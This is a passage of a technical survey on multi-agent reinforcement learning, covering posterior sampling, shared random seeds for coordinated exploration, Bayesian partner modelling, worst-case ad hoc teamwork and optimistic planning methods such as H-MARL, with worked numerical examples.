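Both terms contain the same two policies, so their difference comes only from the error in player 1's model. This error counts only for the states and joint actions that the players reach, and it shrinks with each visit. The opponent can steer the game toward parts that player 1 knows little about, but player 1 then learns about them.

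The benchmark is modest, though. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose at random, which earns 0 on average. A player who does this against an opponent who always plays rock has no regret by this definition, even though paper would win every round.

#### Predator and prey

In the experiment, two players move on a 3 × 3 grid whose edges wrap around. Player 1, the prey, earns more the farther it is from player 2. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.75, in the opposite direction with probability 0.05, and to each side with probability 0.1. The players know the rewards but not these probabilities. Each episode lasts ten steps.

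The prior is a Dirichlet distribution with a count of 1/9 for each of the nine cells, so it has the weight of a single observation. Under this prior, neither player's move affects the other's position. This leaves 72 distributions to learn, compared with 1,296 if every combination of the two players' positions and moves had its own.

Over 50 runs, player 1's regret was highest against an opponent who knew the true game and played its equilibrium. It was lowest against fictitious play, in which the opponent assumes player 1 will keep choosing each action as often as it has in the past, and plays the best response. When both players used posterior sampling, regret stayed near zero. This is weak evidence of learning, and the fully informed opponent is a better test, because one player's regret is the negative of the other's and two equally poor players could also have regret near zero.

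The experiment also has far too few episodes for the bound to be informative. With 81 states, four actions per player and ten steps, the bound stays at or above the largest possible regret, 2HK, until about 12 billion episodes. The theorem's contribution is the rate at which regret grows.

The proof assumes a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions, a prior that correctly describes how likely each game is, and players who can see their opponent's actions. Yueh and colleagues note that an earlier method for players who cannot see these actions has a regret that depends on K^(2/3). After a million episodes, K^(2/3) is 10,000, whereas √K is 1,000. Yueh and colleagues leave games that are not zero-sum to future work.

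### Teams have to sample together

In a zero-sum game, the players can sample from the posterior independently because neither relies on the other to carry out part of a joint plan. Teammates who sample independently can end up following incompatible plans. Suppose two robots face two doors, one of which is locked. The other opens only if both robots push it at the same time, and their posterior gives each door a 50% chance of being the unlocked one. If each robot draws its own sample, they go to different doors half the time and learn nothing. If the door needed five robots, all five would choose the same door only one time in 16.

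A shared random seed fixes this by making both robots draw the same sample. They then always push the same door, and the first attempt shows which one is unlocked. They also need a common rule for breaking ties, since a sampled model might have two equally good joint policies.

A shared seed works fully only if the robots also share a posterior. Suppose one robot gives the left door a 50% chance and the other, having seen more, gives it 70%. Both draw the same random number between 0 and 1, and each goes left if the number is below its own estimate. They choose different doors 20% of the time, which is still less than the 50% they would get with independent draws.

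*Regret Bounds for Decentralized Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Dynamical Systems* (Asghari, Ouyang and Nayyar, 2020) studies two agents that each control a separate system with linear dynamics, connected only by a shared cost. If the agents don't know the dynamics and cannot communicate, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret per step shrinks toward zero. If only one system is unknown and its agent sends its state to the other, regret can grow as slowly as √T over T steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. To achieve this, both agents solve the same imaginary single-agent problem, built from information they both have, and each adjusts the solution to what it observes.

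### Parallel learners should often sample apart

Many results on posterior sampling with several agents concern a different setting, called concurrent reinforcement learning, in which each agent acts in its own copy of the same environment and the agents pool their data. No agent's reward depends on what the others do, so their actions don't need to match, and the agents may learn faster by trying different things.

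In *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018) argue that agents learning concurrently need to adapt to new data immediately, commit to multi-step plans, and divide exploration among themselves. Drawing a new model at every step prevents them from committing to a plan. In a chain of 100 states with an unknown reward at one end and a penalty at the other, agents that did this kept changing direction and almost never reached either end. Agents that act optimistically on the same data all make the same choice, so they don't divide exploration.

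Their method, seed sampling, gives each agent its own fixed random seed. For Dirichlet counts of 5, 2 and 2, the agent draws groups of five, two and two random numbers from an exponential distribution, sums each group, and divides each sum by the total of all three. The result is an exact draw from the posterior. When a new observation raises a count, the agent adds one more number to that group and keeps the old ones, so its sampled model changes only when the data change.

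In one simulation, agents chose among ten paths, each ending in an unknown reward. Optimistic agents needed a team of 100,000 to match the average regret of 100 agents using seed sampling. The prior variance of each reward was over 100 and the noise variance was only 1, so the first visit to a path cut the variance to about 1 and the second cut it only to 0.5. Because the optimistic agents all took the same path, most of them added little information. In a harder route-finding task, optimistic agents had 49.9% more total regret than agents using seed sampling, and agents that resampled at every step had 191% more. These are simulation results, without a regret bound.

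Diversity is less important when outcomes are noisy. *Cooperative Online Learning in Stochastic and Adversarial MDPs* (2022) shows that m agents following the same policy can achieve an average regret close to the theoretical optimum, because they still collect m times as much data. In *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (2026), m agents choose repeatedly among a fixed set of options. They all take the same option based on one shared sample, and each agent's regret still falls roughly as 1/√m.

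Two papers prove comparable results for methods that add random noise to the data instead of computing a posterior. *Concurrent Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that regret per agent falls as 1/√N with N agents, even in the worst environment. *Randomized Exploration in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bounds the total regret of M agents by a multiple of d^(3/2) H² √(MK), again ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of features in a linear model of the environment and K is the number of episodes per agent. Without communication, the bound would be √M times larger. The agents need to exchange data only about dHM² times, which hardly grows with K.

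Despite the word "cooperative" in the title, Hsu and colleagues also study agents in parallel copies, so neither guarantee covers two robots that must lift an object together. A team that trains in ten simulators at once could combine both ideas by having the robots in each simulator share a seed and using a different seed for each simulator.

### Approximations for neural networks

With millions of weights, an exact posterior is out of reach. Researchers have several substitutes.

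**Adding noise to the data.** Dimakopoulou, Osband and Van Roy (2018), in *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, extend seed sampling to networks f with weights θ. Each agent draws random weights θ̂ from a prior with variance λ and a noise term zⱼ with variance v for each observation, and then fits

θ = argmin { (1/v) Σⱼ (yⱼ + zⱼ − f_θ(xⱼ))² + (1/λ) ‖θ − θ̂‖² }

The result is an exact draw from the posterior if f is linear and the noise is normal, and an approximate draw if f is a network. With a prior mean of 0 and v = λ = 1, this method gives a standard deviation of 0.30 after ten failed lifts, where the bootstrap gave no spread. The standard deviation depends on v and λ, which the designer has to choose.

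**Adding noise to the training.** The Langevin method adds a random step to each gradient update:

w ← w − η∇L(w) + √(2η/β) ε

L is the training loss, η is the learning rate, β controls the noise, and ε is a standard normal draw. The weights keep changing, and under suitable conditions they visit values roughly in proportion to their posterior probability.

Hsu and colleagues tested both kinds of noise in deep Q-learning. On a 25-state chain with fewer than three agents, Bootstrapped DQN did about as well as the method that adds noise to rewards, but with three agents both noisy methods beat all the baselines. Both also beat the baselines when four agents learned different versions of Super Mario Bros., where the Langevin method did clearly better than adding noise to rewards. Hsu and colleagues suggest that adding noise to rewards amounts to assuming a normal posterior, which may fit such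 a game badly.

To use the **Laplace approximation**, the designer trains one network and measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their final values. The data leave the weights more uncertain in directions where the loss rises more slowly. This gives a normal distribution around the trained weights, which takes little compute to sample. But the full covariance matrix for a million weights has a trillion entries, so practical versions simplify it. The samples also all lie near one solution.

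**Last-layer methods.** These treat everything except the network's final layer as fixed. If φ(h, a) is the list of features that the final layer receives, then Q is a weighted sum of these features, and the posterior over the weights has an exact formula:

Var[Q(h, a)] = φ(h, a)ᵀ ( I/λ + ΦᵀΦ/v )⁻¹ φ(h, a)

Φ is the table of features for all past steps. With 100 features, the matrix to invert is only 100 × 100. But if the network has learned nearly the same features for an untried joint lift as for a thousand failed lone lifts, the formula will assign almost no uncertainty to the joint lift.

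**Epistemic neural networks** take an extra random input z. Training makes the outputs fit the data for every z but lets them differ away from the data, so each z represents one plausible function. An ordinary ensemble is the special case in which z is a member's index. In a team, agents that share a network could also use the same z as their seed.

When any of these methods estimates Q-values, its posterior is Bayesian in a looser sense than a posterior over the game itself, because Bayes' rule assumes fixed observations and the training targets change with the network's own estimates and with partners' policies.

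### Rewarding the agent for what it doesn't know

Posterior sampling explores only through the randomness of its draws. An agent can also compute its posterior uncertainty and treat it as a reward. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, do this for a single agent. They plan with the average model under the posterior, using the reward

r′ = (1 − P) r + P E, with P = E / E_max

where r is the estimated reward, E the epistemic uncertainty about the action's reward and next state, and E_max its largest value, usually set by the prior. When uncertainty is high, the agent largely ignores its estimate of the reward. Suppose E_max = 1 and E = 0.9, and the estimate could easily come out as either 0 or 0.8. An ordinary bonus, r + E, would give 0.9 or 1.7, whereas EUBRL gives 0.81 or 0.89. An unreliable estimate therefore has much less influence on where the agent explores.

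Ma and Lee prove that the regret is nearly the lowest possible for a broad class of priors, including Dirichlet priors on transitions combined with normal priors on rewards. On two small standard tasks, over 500 runs of 1,000 steps each, the average returns were:

| Method | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Average model, no bonus | 3078 | 233 |
| Posterior sampling | 3158 | 377 |
| EUBRL | 3473 | 395 |

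The best older bonus method scored 3465 on Chain, so most of the gain on that task comes from having a bonus at all. EUBRL's advantage was larger on harder tasks. In DeepSea, where a single reward lies at the far corner of a grid, posterior sampling scaled poorly with grid size, while EUBRL with a more exploratory prior solved every noisy version tested. On another task, a "tied" prior, which pools the counts from all states, reduced the number of steps needed.

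The prior can also make the method fail. Ma and Lee construct a choice between two options in which the prior is wrong and has so little uncertainty that the agent is likely to keep choosing the worse option indefinitely. Normal-gamma priors, which also estimate the noise in rewards, can fail in a different way. If the first few rewards are identical, the estimated noise may drop to almost zero, and the epistemic uncertainty drops with it.

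The experiments involve only one agent. Two robots with the same data would compute the same EUBRL policy, so if they also broke ties the same way, they could explore the two doors together without a shared seed. However, parallel learners would lose the diversity that separate seeds provide.

### Posterior or ensemble

| Method | Main cost | Source of the prior | Distinct samples |
|---|---|---|---|
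| Exact posterior over a finite game | Solving a sampled game every episode | Stated counts and distributions | Unlimited |
| Gaussian process | Grows with the cube of the data | Kernel | Unlimited |
| Ensemble of K networks | Training K networks | Mostly random starting weights | K |
| Noise added to the data | One fit per sample | Chosen noise and weight distribution | One per fit |
| Laplace or last layer | One network and a matrix | Penalty on the weights | Unlimited, but all near one solution or with the same features |
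| Epistemic neural network | One network with an extra input | Network design and starting weights | Unlimited |

An exact posterior is practical for games like the 3 × 3 grid, so there is little reason to use an ensemble there. Exact posteriors quickly become impractical with more agents, because every joint action in every state needs its own counts unless the prior links them.

An ensemble doesn't need an explicit prior, but the prior implied by its random starting weights is hard to inspect. An explicit prior can be just as wrong, as the counterexample for EUBRL shows, but a designer can read and correct it.

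The number of models sampled from the posterior matters when the agent considers the truth unlikely. Suppose the posterior gives a 10% chance that a joint lift works. If an ensemble's five members behave like independent draws from that posterior, there is a 59% chance that the lift works in none of them. In that case, robots that follow a randomly chosen member will not try the lift until training changes the estimates. Posterior sampling draws a new model every episode, so the robots would try the lift within ten episodes on average.

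Ensembles can use the shared seed, however. If two robots have identical ensembles and draw the same member, both lift in 40% of episodes in the earlier five-estimator example, up from 16%.

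## Uncertainty about the other agents

To predict whether its partner will lift, a robot needs a belief about the partner as well as one about the game. The most common approach starts from a list of possible types, each a complete rule for choosing actions given the history so far. The robot updates its belief over these types by Bayes' rule whenever the partner acts. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) traces this idea to game theory in the 1960s and notes that a few observations are often enough to identify a partner if its true type, or a similar one, is on the list.

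Researchers call the wider problem ad hoc teamwork. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for this research, defines it as cooperating with teammates whose behaviour the agent does not know in advance and with whom it cannot coordinate beforehand.

### Updating a belief about a partner

Suppose the partner beside the heavy object is either a "lifter", which lifts 90% of the time, or a "wanderer", which lifts 10% of the time. The robot starts with even odds. If it sees one lift, Bayes' rule gives

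P(lifter | lift) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Each lift multiplies the odds in favour of a lifter by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so two lifts take them from even to 81 to 1, a probability of about 98.8%. Each round without a lift divides the odds by 9.

| What the partner did | Probability of a lifter | Chance of a lift next | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
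| Lifted once | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.058 |
| Lifted twice | 0.988 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.008 |
| Lifted once, then did not | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The aleatoric part stays the same because the two types are equally unpredictable from one round to the next. The epistemic part falls quickly because the prior allows only two kinds of partner. If the robot had initially considered every lifting probability equally likely, its epistemic variance after two lifts would be 0.038, about five times as high.

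### What an informative action is worth

Suppose lifting the heavy object together gives a reward of 1, trying to lift it alone gives −1, and lifting a lighter object elsewhere gives 0.5 every round. The robot sees what its partner does only if it tries to lift the heavy object. If the partner is equally likely to help or not, trying has an expected reward of 0, so with one round left the robot should take the lighter object.

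With more rounds left, the attempt also provides information. If the partner lifts, the heavy object is worth 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 a round from then on. If it does not, the robot can switch to the lighter object. The average over both cases is 0.57 a round, compared with 0.5 without the attempt. The attempt itself loses 0.5, so a robot that decides for good after one attempt needs at least eight further rounds to come out ahead. If it keeps updating its belief and can still switch objects, five further rounds are enough.

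Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, built this calculation into the Q-value. Their agent's belief b combines a posterior over games, a posterior over the other agents' strategies, the current state and the relevant history:

Q(aᵢ, b) = Σ P(a₋ᵢ | b) Σ P(s′, r | aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, b) [ r + γ V(b′) ]

Here a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions, b′ is the updated belief, and V(b′) is the highest Q-value under that belief. The agent needs no exploration bonus because the equation already includes the benefit of new information for later choices. If the prior includes strategies that respond to the agent's actions, the equation also accounts for the agent's influence on the others.

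The equation is generally too hard to solve, so Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tested two approximations. One looks one step ahead at how beliefs might change. The other samples games from the posterior and gives each action a bonus for how much the agent would gain by learning that action's true value. The second method averages over the partner's possible strategies before computing the bonus, so the bonus rewards learning about the game but not about the partner.

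In one test, two players each choose one of three actions. They earn 10 if both choose the first or both choose the third, and 2 if both choose the second. If one chooses the first and the other the third, they lose 20. All other combinations earn 0. A player who expects its partner to choose at random values the first and third actions at −3.3 each and the second at 0.67, so two cautious players both choose the second and earn 2 instead of 10.

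With γ = 0.95, the sampling method reached one of the two best outcomes in 25 of 30 runs and the one-step method in 14. Three older methods that optimistically pursue the best outcome reached it in almost every run, but both Bayesian methods earned more discounted reward because they incurred fewer penalties. When the penalty rose to 100 and the agents had accurate prior knowledge of the possible rewards, they settled for the reward of 2 in most runs. Settling for 2 is sensible if rewards during learning matter, but a team that will use its final policy for years might prefer to accept the penalties.

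### Bayes-adaptive models for agents that see only part of the world

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Multiagent Systems with State Uncertainty* (Amato and Oliehoek, 2013) extends Bayesian learning to agents that cannot see the full state and so cannot count how often one state follows another. The method treats these Dirichlet counts as part of the hidden state, and the agents plan with a belief over both the counts and the environment's state. This turns learning into a planning problem with infinitely many states.

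In the team version, the agents share every observation and a central planner chooses the joint action. The agents may be uncertain about the world but not about each other, so the main difficulty is the number of joint actions. In *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014), Amato and Oliehoek study ten agents fighting fires in a row of houses, with 59,049 joint actions. Their method approximates the team's value by combining estimates for the nine neighbouring pairs of agents, which takes only 81 numbers for each history. When the agents knew the model, the pairwise method did much better than ordinary planning, which did only slightly better than random actions. In learning tests, four agents started with a good model of how the fires behaved and a poor model of their own sensors, and the method came close to the reward of a planner that knew the true model.

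The other version takes the view of a single agent whose partners share nothing with it. In *Best Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Multiagent Systems with State Uncertainty*, Oliehoek and Amato give each partner an internal state, such as its memory of past observations. The agent learns how the world and the partner's internal state change together after each action the agent takes. It needs no list of partner policies, because the counts already include their effects. But the counts mix facts about the object with facts about the partner, so a robot that gets a new partner cannot easily keep what it learned about the object.

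Oliehoek and Amato tested this on a task in which two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors. The learning agent came close to the best possible reward within 250 episodes, even when it did not know its partner's policy, though that partner just listened at every step. In a 2 × 2 grid where the agent had to find its partner and stay with it, it improved but was still well short of the optimum after 250 episodes.

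### Learning to form beliefs

Exact Bayesian updates become impractical when partners can follow a huge range of strategies. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) describes a shift from Bayesian updates over a list of partner types to neural networks that learn to represent partners.

Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained such a network to produce an approximate posterior. Their method, MeLIBA, works as follows:

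1. Draw partners from a chosen prior and play a game with them.
2. Feed the history so far to an encoder network, which outputs the mean and standard deviation of several hidden variables describing each partner.
3. Train a second network to predict the partners' future actions from these variables.
4. Train the agent's policy on the current state together with the means and standard deviations, so that it can act differently when it is unsure.

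Some of the hidden variables describe a partner's permanent "character" and others its changing "mental state". The distinction mattered in a game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each can swerve. The partner swerved only after the agent had swerved once, twice or three times in a row, depending on the partner's type. MeLIBA learned the best strategy: keep swerving until the partner does, then exploit the pattern this reveals. A version with only the permanent variables could not solve the game.

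In a cooperative game of collecting coloured coins, MeLIBA scored 10.1. A recurrent network given the same history but not trained to predict its partner scored 7.7, and a policy that could not adapt scored 1.3. The permanent variables alone were enough in this game. The scores are averages over only three training runs, and the test partners came from the same three hand-written types as the training partners.

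A correct belief is useful only if the agent acts on it. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula et al., 2026) studies this in Overcooked, a cooking game, with agents that plan using a language model. Its BayesBeliefAgent maintains a belief about which skill its partner is using, such as chopping or washing. If the agent was confident about the skill but the partner's actions become very unlikely under it, the agent interrupts its task and replans.

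In an open kitchen, BayesBeliefAgent identified its partner's skill correctly 79% of the time, and ProAgent, an earlier language-model agent, 78%. Even when their estimates were right, ProAgent chose an unhelpful task 41% of the time, compared with 20% for BayesBeliefAgent. With partners that preferred plating and washing, BayesBeliefAgent scored 1,533 and ProAgent 732. Replanning every ten steps scored nearly as much, 1,490, but took 43 new plans per episode instead of two. Agents trained in the game by reinforcement learning did better in most settings. In a kitchen where neither cook could finish a dish alone, all the language-model agents scored close to zero.

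### Objections to relying on a belief

#### The true partner may not be on the list

Suppose the partner lifts half the time, but the robot considers only lifters and wanderers. After 100 rounds, there is a 92% chance that the robot is at least 98.8% sure of one of these two wrong types. Bayes' rule compares only the types the robot considers, so it cannot reveal that all of them fit badly.

A separate check can test whether each assumed type fits the other agent's behaviour. A lifter would lift about 90 times in 100 rounds, give or take three, so 50 lifts clearly rule out that type. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) presents an automatic test of this kind that was accurate in the paper's experiments and needed little computation. A robot that rejects every type still needs a better model or a safe fallback.

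A small error in the model may do little harm. Oliehoek and Amato prove that if the assumed and true probabilities of each of the partner's actions differ by at most ε, the value of any plan changes by at most

ε |Aⱼ| γ R_max / (1 − γ)²

over an unlimited horizon, where |Aⱼ| is the number of actions the partner has. With six actions, γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.001 changes the value by at most 2.3 out of a possible 20. For an error of 0.05, the bound is 114, which guarantees nothing.

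#### A learning partner makes old evidence misleading

If a lifter becomes a wanderer after 100 rounds, the robot needs about another 100 rounds to consider the two types equally likely again. It can adapt faster if it assumes a 5% chance that its partner changes type before each round. Its confidence that the partner is a lifter then never exceeds about 99.3%, and two consecutive rounds without a lift reduce it from that maximum to 16%. However, one chance failure by a partner that is still a lifter reduces it to 65%, which makes the lighter object look better for the next round.

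Albrecht and colleagues show that the usual update can also rule out every type. If one type always chooses A, another always chooses B, and the partner switches between them, the robot eventually gives both types a probability of zero. Adding up the probabilities each type assigned to the partner's actions, instead of multiplying them, fixes this case but can leave the robot permanently unsure in others. If the partner always chooses A and the list also includes a type that picks A or B at random, the robot gives the correct type a probability of only two thirds, however long they play.

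MeLIBA can handle partners that adapt within an episode, but it assumes that their memory resets between episodes. For partners that remember earlier episodes, Zintgraf and colleagues suggest adding a prior over the partners' learning algorithms, but they leave this much harder problem to future work.

#### Beliefs about beliefs have no natural end

The partner may have its own belief about the robot, including what the robot believes about the partner, and so on. Most methods that model this reasoning stop after a fixed number of levels, and the action they choose can depend on what they assume about the lowest level. If the lowest-level partner lifts one time in six, a robot that reasons one level above it takes the lighter object. A partner that expects this also takes the lighter object, as do agents at every higher level. If the lowest-level partner is a lifter instead, agents at every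 level lift.

A type can avoid the regress by describing only how the partner responds to the history, not why. This covers partners that reason about the robot, provided the designer can write down how they would behave. The approach still has limits, as Albrecht and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that in some games, players with beliefs about each other cannot predict correctly and also play optimally given those beliefs.

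#### Testing a partner can be dangerous

In another of their examples, the partner cooperates as long as the agent does. If the agent defects, the partner permanently stops cooperating with probability 0.1 or 0.5, depending on its type. If the two types are equally likely, a single defection has a 30% chance of ending cooperation for good. The agent would also learn nothing useful from defecting, because the two types behave identically while it cooperates.

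An agent that plans with both types can predict this and leave its partner alone. But if its prior contains only forgiving partners, it will underestimate the danger. Considering the value of information therefore protects the agent only from reactions its prior includes.

### Planning for the worst partner

An agent can also choose the policy that performs best with the worst partner it might meet, which requires no belief about its actual partner. In the example with the lighter object, the robot would never try the heavy one, because lifting beside a wanderer loses 0.8 a round on average. It always earns 0.5 a round, so no partner can trick it. But with a lifter it gives up 0.3 a round forever, because seeing the partner lift does not change which partner would be worst. A robot with a belief would learn to cooperate, though a hostile partner could lift twice to gain its trust and then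 let go.

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, train against the worst mixture of partners instead of a fixed one:

max_π min_β Σ_σ β(σ) U(π, σ)

U(π, σ) is the average reward of policy π with partners σ, and β is the probability of meeting them. The resulting policy does at least as well with any other mixture of the training partners, but this guarantee does not cover partners outside the training set. In the paper's experiments, which included cooking tasks, the method was more robust than training with copies of the agent or with a uniform mixture of partners.

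Villin and colleagues also consider minimising the largest regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward with the same partners. This leaves more room for cooperation than maximising the worst-case reward. In a single round, the robot's regret is 0.3 if it ignores a lifter and 1.3 if it tries to lift with a wanderer. If it lifts 19% of the time, its expected regret is 0.24 with either partner. Maximising the worst-case reward would mean never lifting. Villin and colleagues recommend the worst-case reward where falling below some level is unacceptable, as in surgery. *ROTATE* (2025) also minimises worst-case regret, but considers only competent teammates, so the agent does not have to prepare for pure sabotage.

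Agents can combine beliefs about their teammates with worst-case planning. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) consider teams in which one member may malfunction or come under an attacker's control. Each agent updates its belief about which teammates are reliable, and assumes that an unreliable one will do as much harm as possible. It can therefore cooperate with teammates it trusts and avoid the excessive caution that comes from treating every teammate as a likely enemy. The method outperformed earlier ones in foraging and StarCraft II, against both deliberate attackers and teammates that acted at random. RHC-UCRL, covered later, instead plans against an adversary under explicit safety constraints.

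Li and colleagues prove that, after enough time, acting on the updated belief does at least as well against a worst-case attacker as acting on the prior alone. The proof relies on the belief converging to the truth, but an attacker that behaves exactly like a reliable teammate until the decisive moment gives the other agents no evidence to update on before it causes harm.

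## Using uncertainty to explore efficiently

An agent that tracks the uncertainty in its estimates can explore where that uncertainty is highest. Suppose a robot must pass through ten rooms, each with six possible actions, only one of which is right, and any wrong action sends it back to the start. If it acts at random, it succeeds about once in 60 million attempts (6¹⁰). If it repeats the actions that worked and never repeats one that failed, it needs at most 51 attempts, because each room has only five wrong actions. If two robots must find the right joint action in each room, random choice succeeds once in 36¹⁰ attempts, while directed search takes at most 351. Directed exploration therefore works well for long tasks, but each extra robot still multiplies the number of joint actions to test by six, and the robots have to agree on which one to test next.

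### The argument for optimism

Optimism means choosing the policy with the highest value that is still plausible. Let V(π) be the true value of a policy and U(π) an upper bound on it. If π* is the best policy and π is the one with the highest U, then

V(π*) ≤ U(π*) ≤ U(π), so V(π*) − V(π) ≤ U(π) − V(π)

The agent loses at most the amount by which it overrated the policy it chose. If that amount is large, the results will fall well short of its estimate, and the new data will lower U. A pessimistic agent never tries the options it underrates, so it gets no data to correct those estimates.

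The argument holds only if U is a true upper bound and the chosen policy produces data on whatever was uncertain. The second premise can fail when success depends on a partner. Suppose a lone lift gives a reward of −1, and the first robot is optimistic about lifting together while its partner lifts only once in 60 steps. When the first robot lifts, it usually gets neither the reward for a joint lift nor any data on one. On average, it makes 59 lone lifts before its first joint lift. If it keeps one value for each of its own actions, these failures lower its bound for lifting, and it may stop trying. If it instead keeps one value per joint action, its bound for a joint lift stays high, so it keeps lifting and incurring the penalty.

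The argument works again if π is a joint policy that both robots carry out. The robots then need a common plan, which either comes from a central planner or is computed by each robot from the same data with the same tie-breaking rules.

Optimism matters most when exploratory actions are penalized. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, tested this on a pendulum that an agent has to swing upright. Every method succeeded when effort carried no penalty. Once a penalty was added, an agent that averaged over all plausible models left the pendulum hanging, because the expected gain did not outweigh the penalty. Their optimistic method, H-UCRL, still swung it up reliably.

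Searching through all plausible models for the most favourable one is usually intractable. Curi and colleagues avoid this by writing each plausible model as

f̃(s, a) = μ(s, a) + β σ(s, a) η(s, a), with every component of η between −1 and 1

where μ is the predicted next state, σ is its standard deviation and β sets the width of the error bound. The auxiliary function η selects an outcome within the bound. If the model predicts that an object will rise by 10 cm, give or take 4, then η = 1 means 14 cm. An ordinary planner can treat η as an extra set of controls, as if the agent could steer the outcome, so the method is known as hallucinated control. As data accumulate, σ shrinks and so does the imaginary control.

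### H-MARL: optimism in an unknown game

Sessa and colleagues extended the device to several agents, each with its own reward. Their method, H-MARL, assumes that the agents know their rewards but not how the joint action changes the state. Each round has five steps:

1. Fit a model to all transitions so far. For every state and joint action, it gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the next state.
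2. For each agent i, define an optimistic value for every joint policy π:

   UCBᵢ(π) = max_η E[ Σₕ rᵢ(sₕ, aₕ) ], where aₕ = π(sₕ) and sₕ₊₁ = μ(sₕ, aₕ) + β σ(sₕ, aₕ) η(sₕ, aₕ) + noise

3. Compute an equilibrium of the game that has these optimistic values as payoffs. This uses only the model, so it needs no real experience.
4. Play one episode with a joint policy drawn from the equilibrium.
5. Add the new transitions to the data.

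The equilibrium is of a broad type called a coarse correlated equilibrium. A joint policy is drawn at random from a shared distribution, and no agent expects to gain by ignoring the draw and committing to a policy of its own.

The method relies on a calibrated model, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state (before noise) lies within βσ of μ in every coordinate, for all states, joint actions and rounds at once. Gaussian processes meet this condition if the true function is regular enough for the chosen kernel. Neural network ensembles may need recalibration to meet it.

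Under this assumption and some smoothness conditions, agent i's regret after T rounds of H steps satisfies

Rᵢ(T) ≤ L H^(3/2) √( T · I_T )

Regret here compares each round's result with the best the agent could have achieved against the others' policies in that round. I_T is the largest total predictive variance the model could accumulate over T rounds. For common kernels, I_T grows slowly enough that the average regret approaches zero. The proof applies the optimism argument to each agent in turn.

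The constant L contains the factor N^(H/2) for N agents and H steps. With two cars and 150 steps, this factor is 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², so the bound gives no useful estimate of how long learning takes. Low regret also does not guarantee good teamwork. If lifting alone carries a penalty of 1, two robots that never lift have no regret, because neither would gain by lifting while the other does not.

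#### Incompatible hopes

Each agent has its own η, so the agents may plan for different outcomes. Suppose the model predicts that a human-driven car will travel at 10 metres per second, give or take 2. A car behind it may plan for 12, while a car that wants to merge in front may plan for 8. The two cars then compute an equilibrium of an impossible game, in which the human-driven car travels at both speeds at once.

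The regret bound still holds, because it compares each agent's optimistic estimate only with that agent's own results, and one observation of the driver's speed corrects both cars' estimates. But until then, both cars may take risks, assuming the driver will make room. If all agents share one reward, they maximise the same quantity, so the conflict disappears except when there are ties.

#### Driving simulations

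Sessa and colleagues tested H-MARL with two self-driving cars and one simulated human-driven car. In the first scenario, one self-driving car had to merge into the other's lane, and in the second, the cars had to get through an intersection. Only the human driver's behaviour was unknown, and they used a Gaussian process to learn it. To avoid optimising over functions, they sampled five plausible speeds for the human-driven car at each step and kept the most rewarding one.

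| Method | Merging: goals reached | Merging: time | Intersection: goals reached | Intersection: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction | 72.0% | 8.90 s | 88.8% | 9.22 s |
| Thompson sampling | 69.9% | 8.87 s | 87.4% | 9.04 s |
| H-MARL | 80.9% | 8.66 s | 91.9% | 9.02 s |

These are averages over the whole learning period. After about 30 rounds, H-MARL's policies did about as well as policies computed with full knowledge of the driver. Deep Q-networks trained directly on the simulator needed several orders of magnitude more interactions.

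The comparison with Thompson sampling is weaker than it looks because this version drew a new outcome at every step. Posterior sampling is effective because it follows one sampled model for a whole episode. The experiments also set β to 1, and one standard deviation covers a normally distributed error only 68% of the time. This falls well short of the theorem's calibration assumption, so the theorem does not explain why optimism still helped.

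### Novelty bonuses

Many multi-agent methods learn no model and pay agents for novelty instead. Agent i learns from r + β rᵢⁿᵒᵛ, where r is the task reward, rᵢⁿᵒᵛ is the novelty bonus and β now sets its weight. The bonuses measure different things:

| Signal | What it measures | When it matches epistemic uncertainty | Effect of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | How rarely the agent has been in a situation | Every visit teaches equally much and nobody's policy changes | Random details make every observation look new |
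| Random network distillation | How unfamiliar an observation is | Unfamiliar situations are also the ones with uncertain values | Random rewards have no direct effect, but random images do |
| Prediction error | How wrong the last forecast was | Outcomes are not random | The error never falls below the noise |
| EMC | How far a copy lags behind the agents' Q-values | Q-values change because the team has learned something | Averaging dampens it |

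Random network distillation trains one network to copy the outputs of another whose random weights never change, and uses the copying error as an exploration bonus. Because the target is fixed, the error shrinks as an observation becomes familiar, even if the rewards there are random. A bonus based on the error in predicting the environment's outcomes can stay high when those outcomes are random, which can trap an agent in the noisy TV problem.

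Like visit counts, though, random network distillation can miss an untried joint action. If it uses only observations, its bonus shrinks as the robots spend time beside the heavy object, even if they have never lifted it together.

#### EMC: curiosity about Q-values

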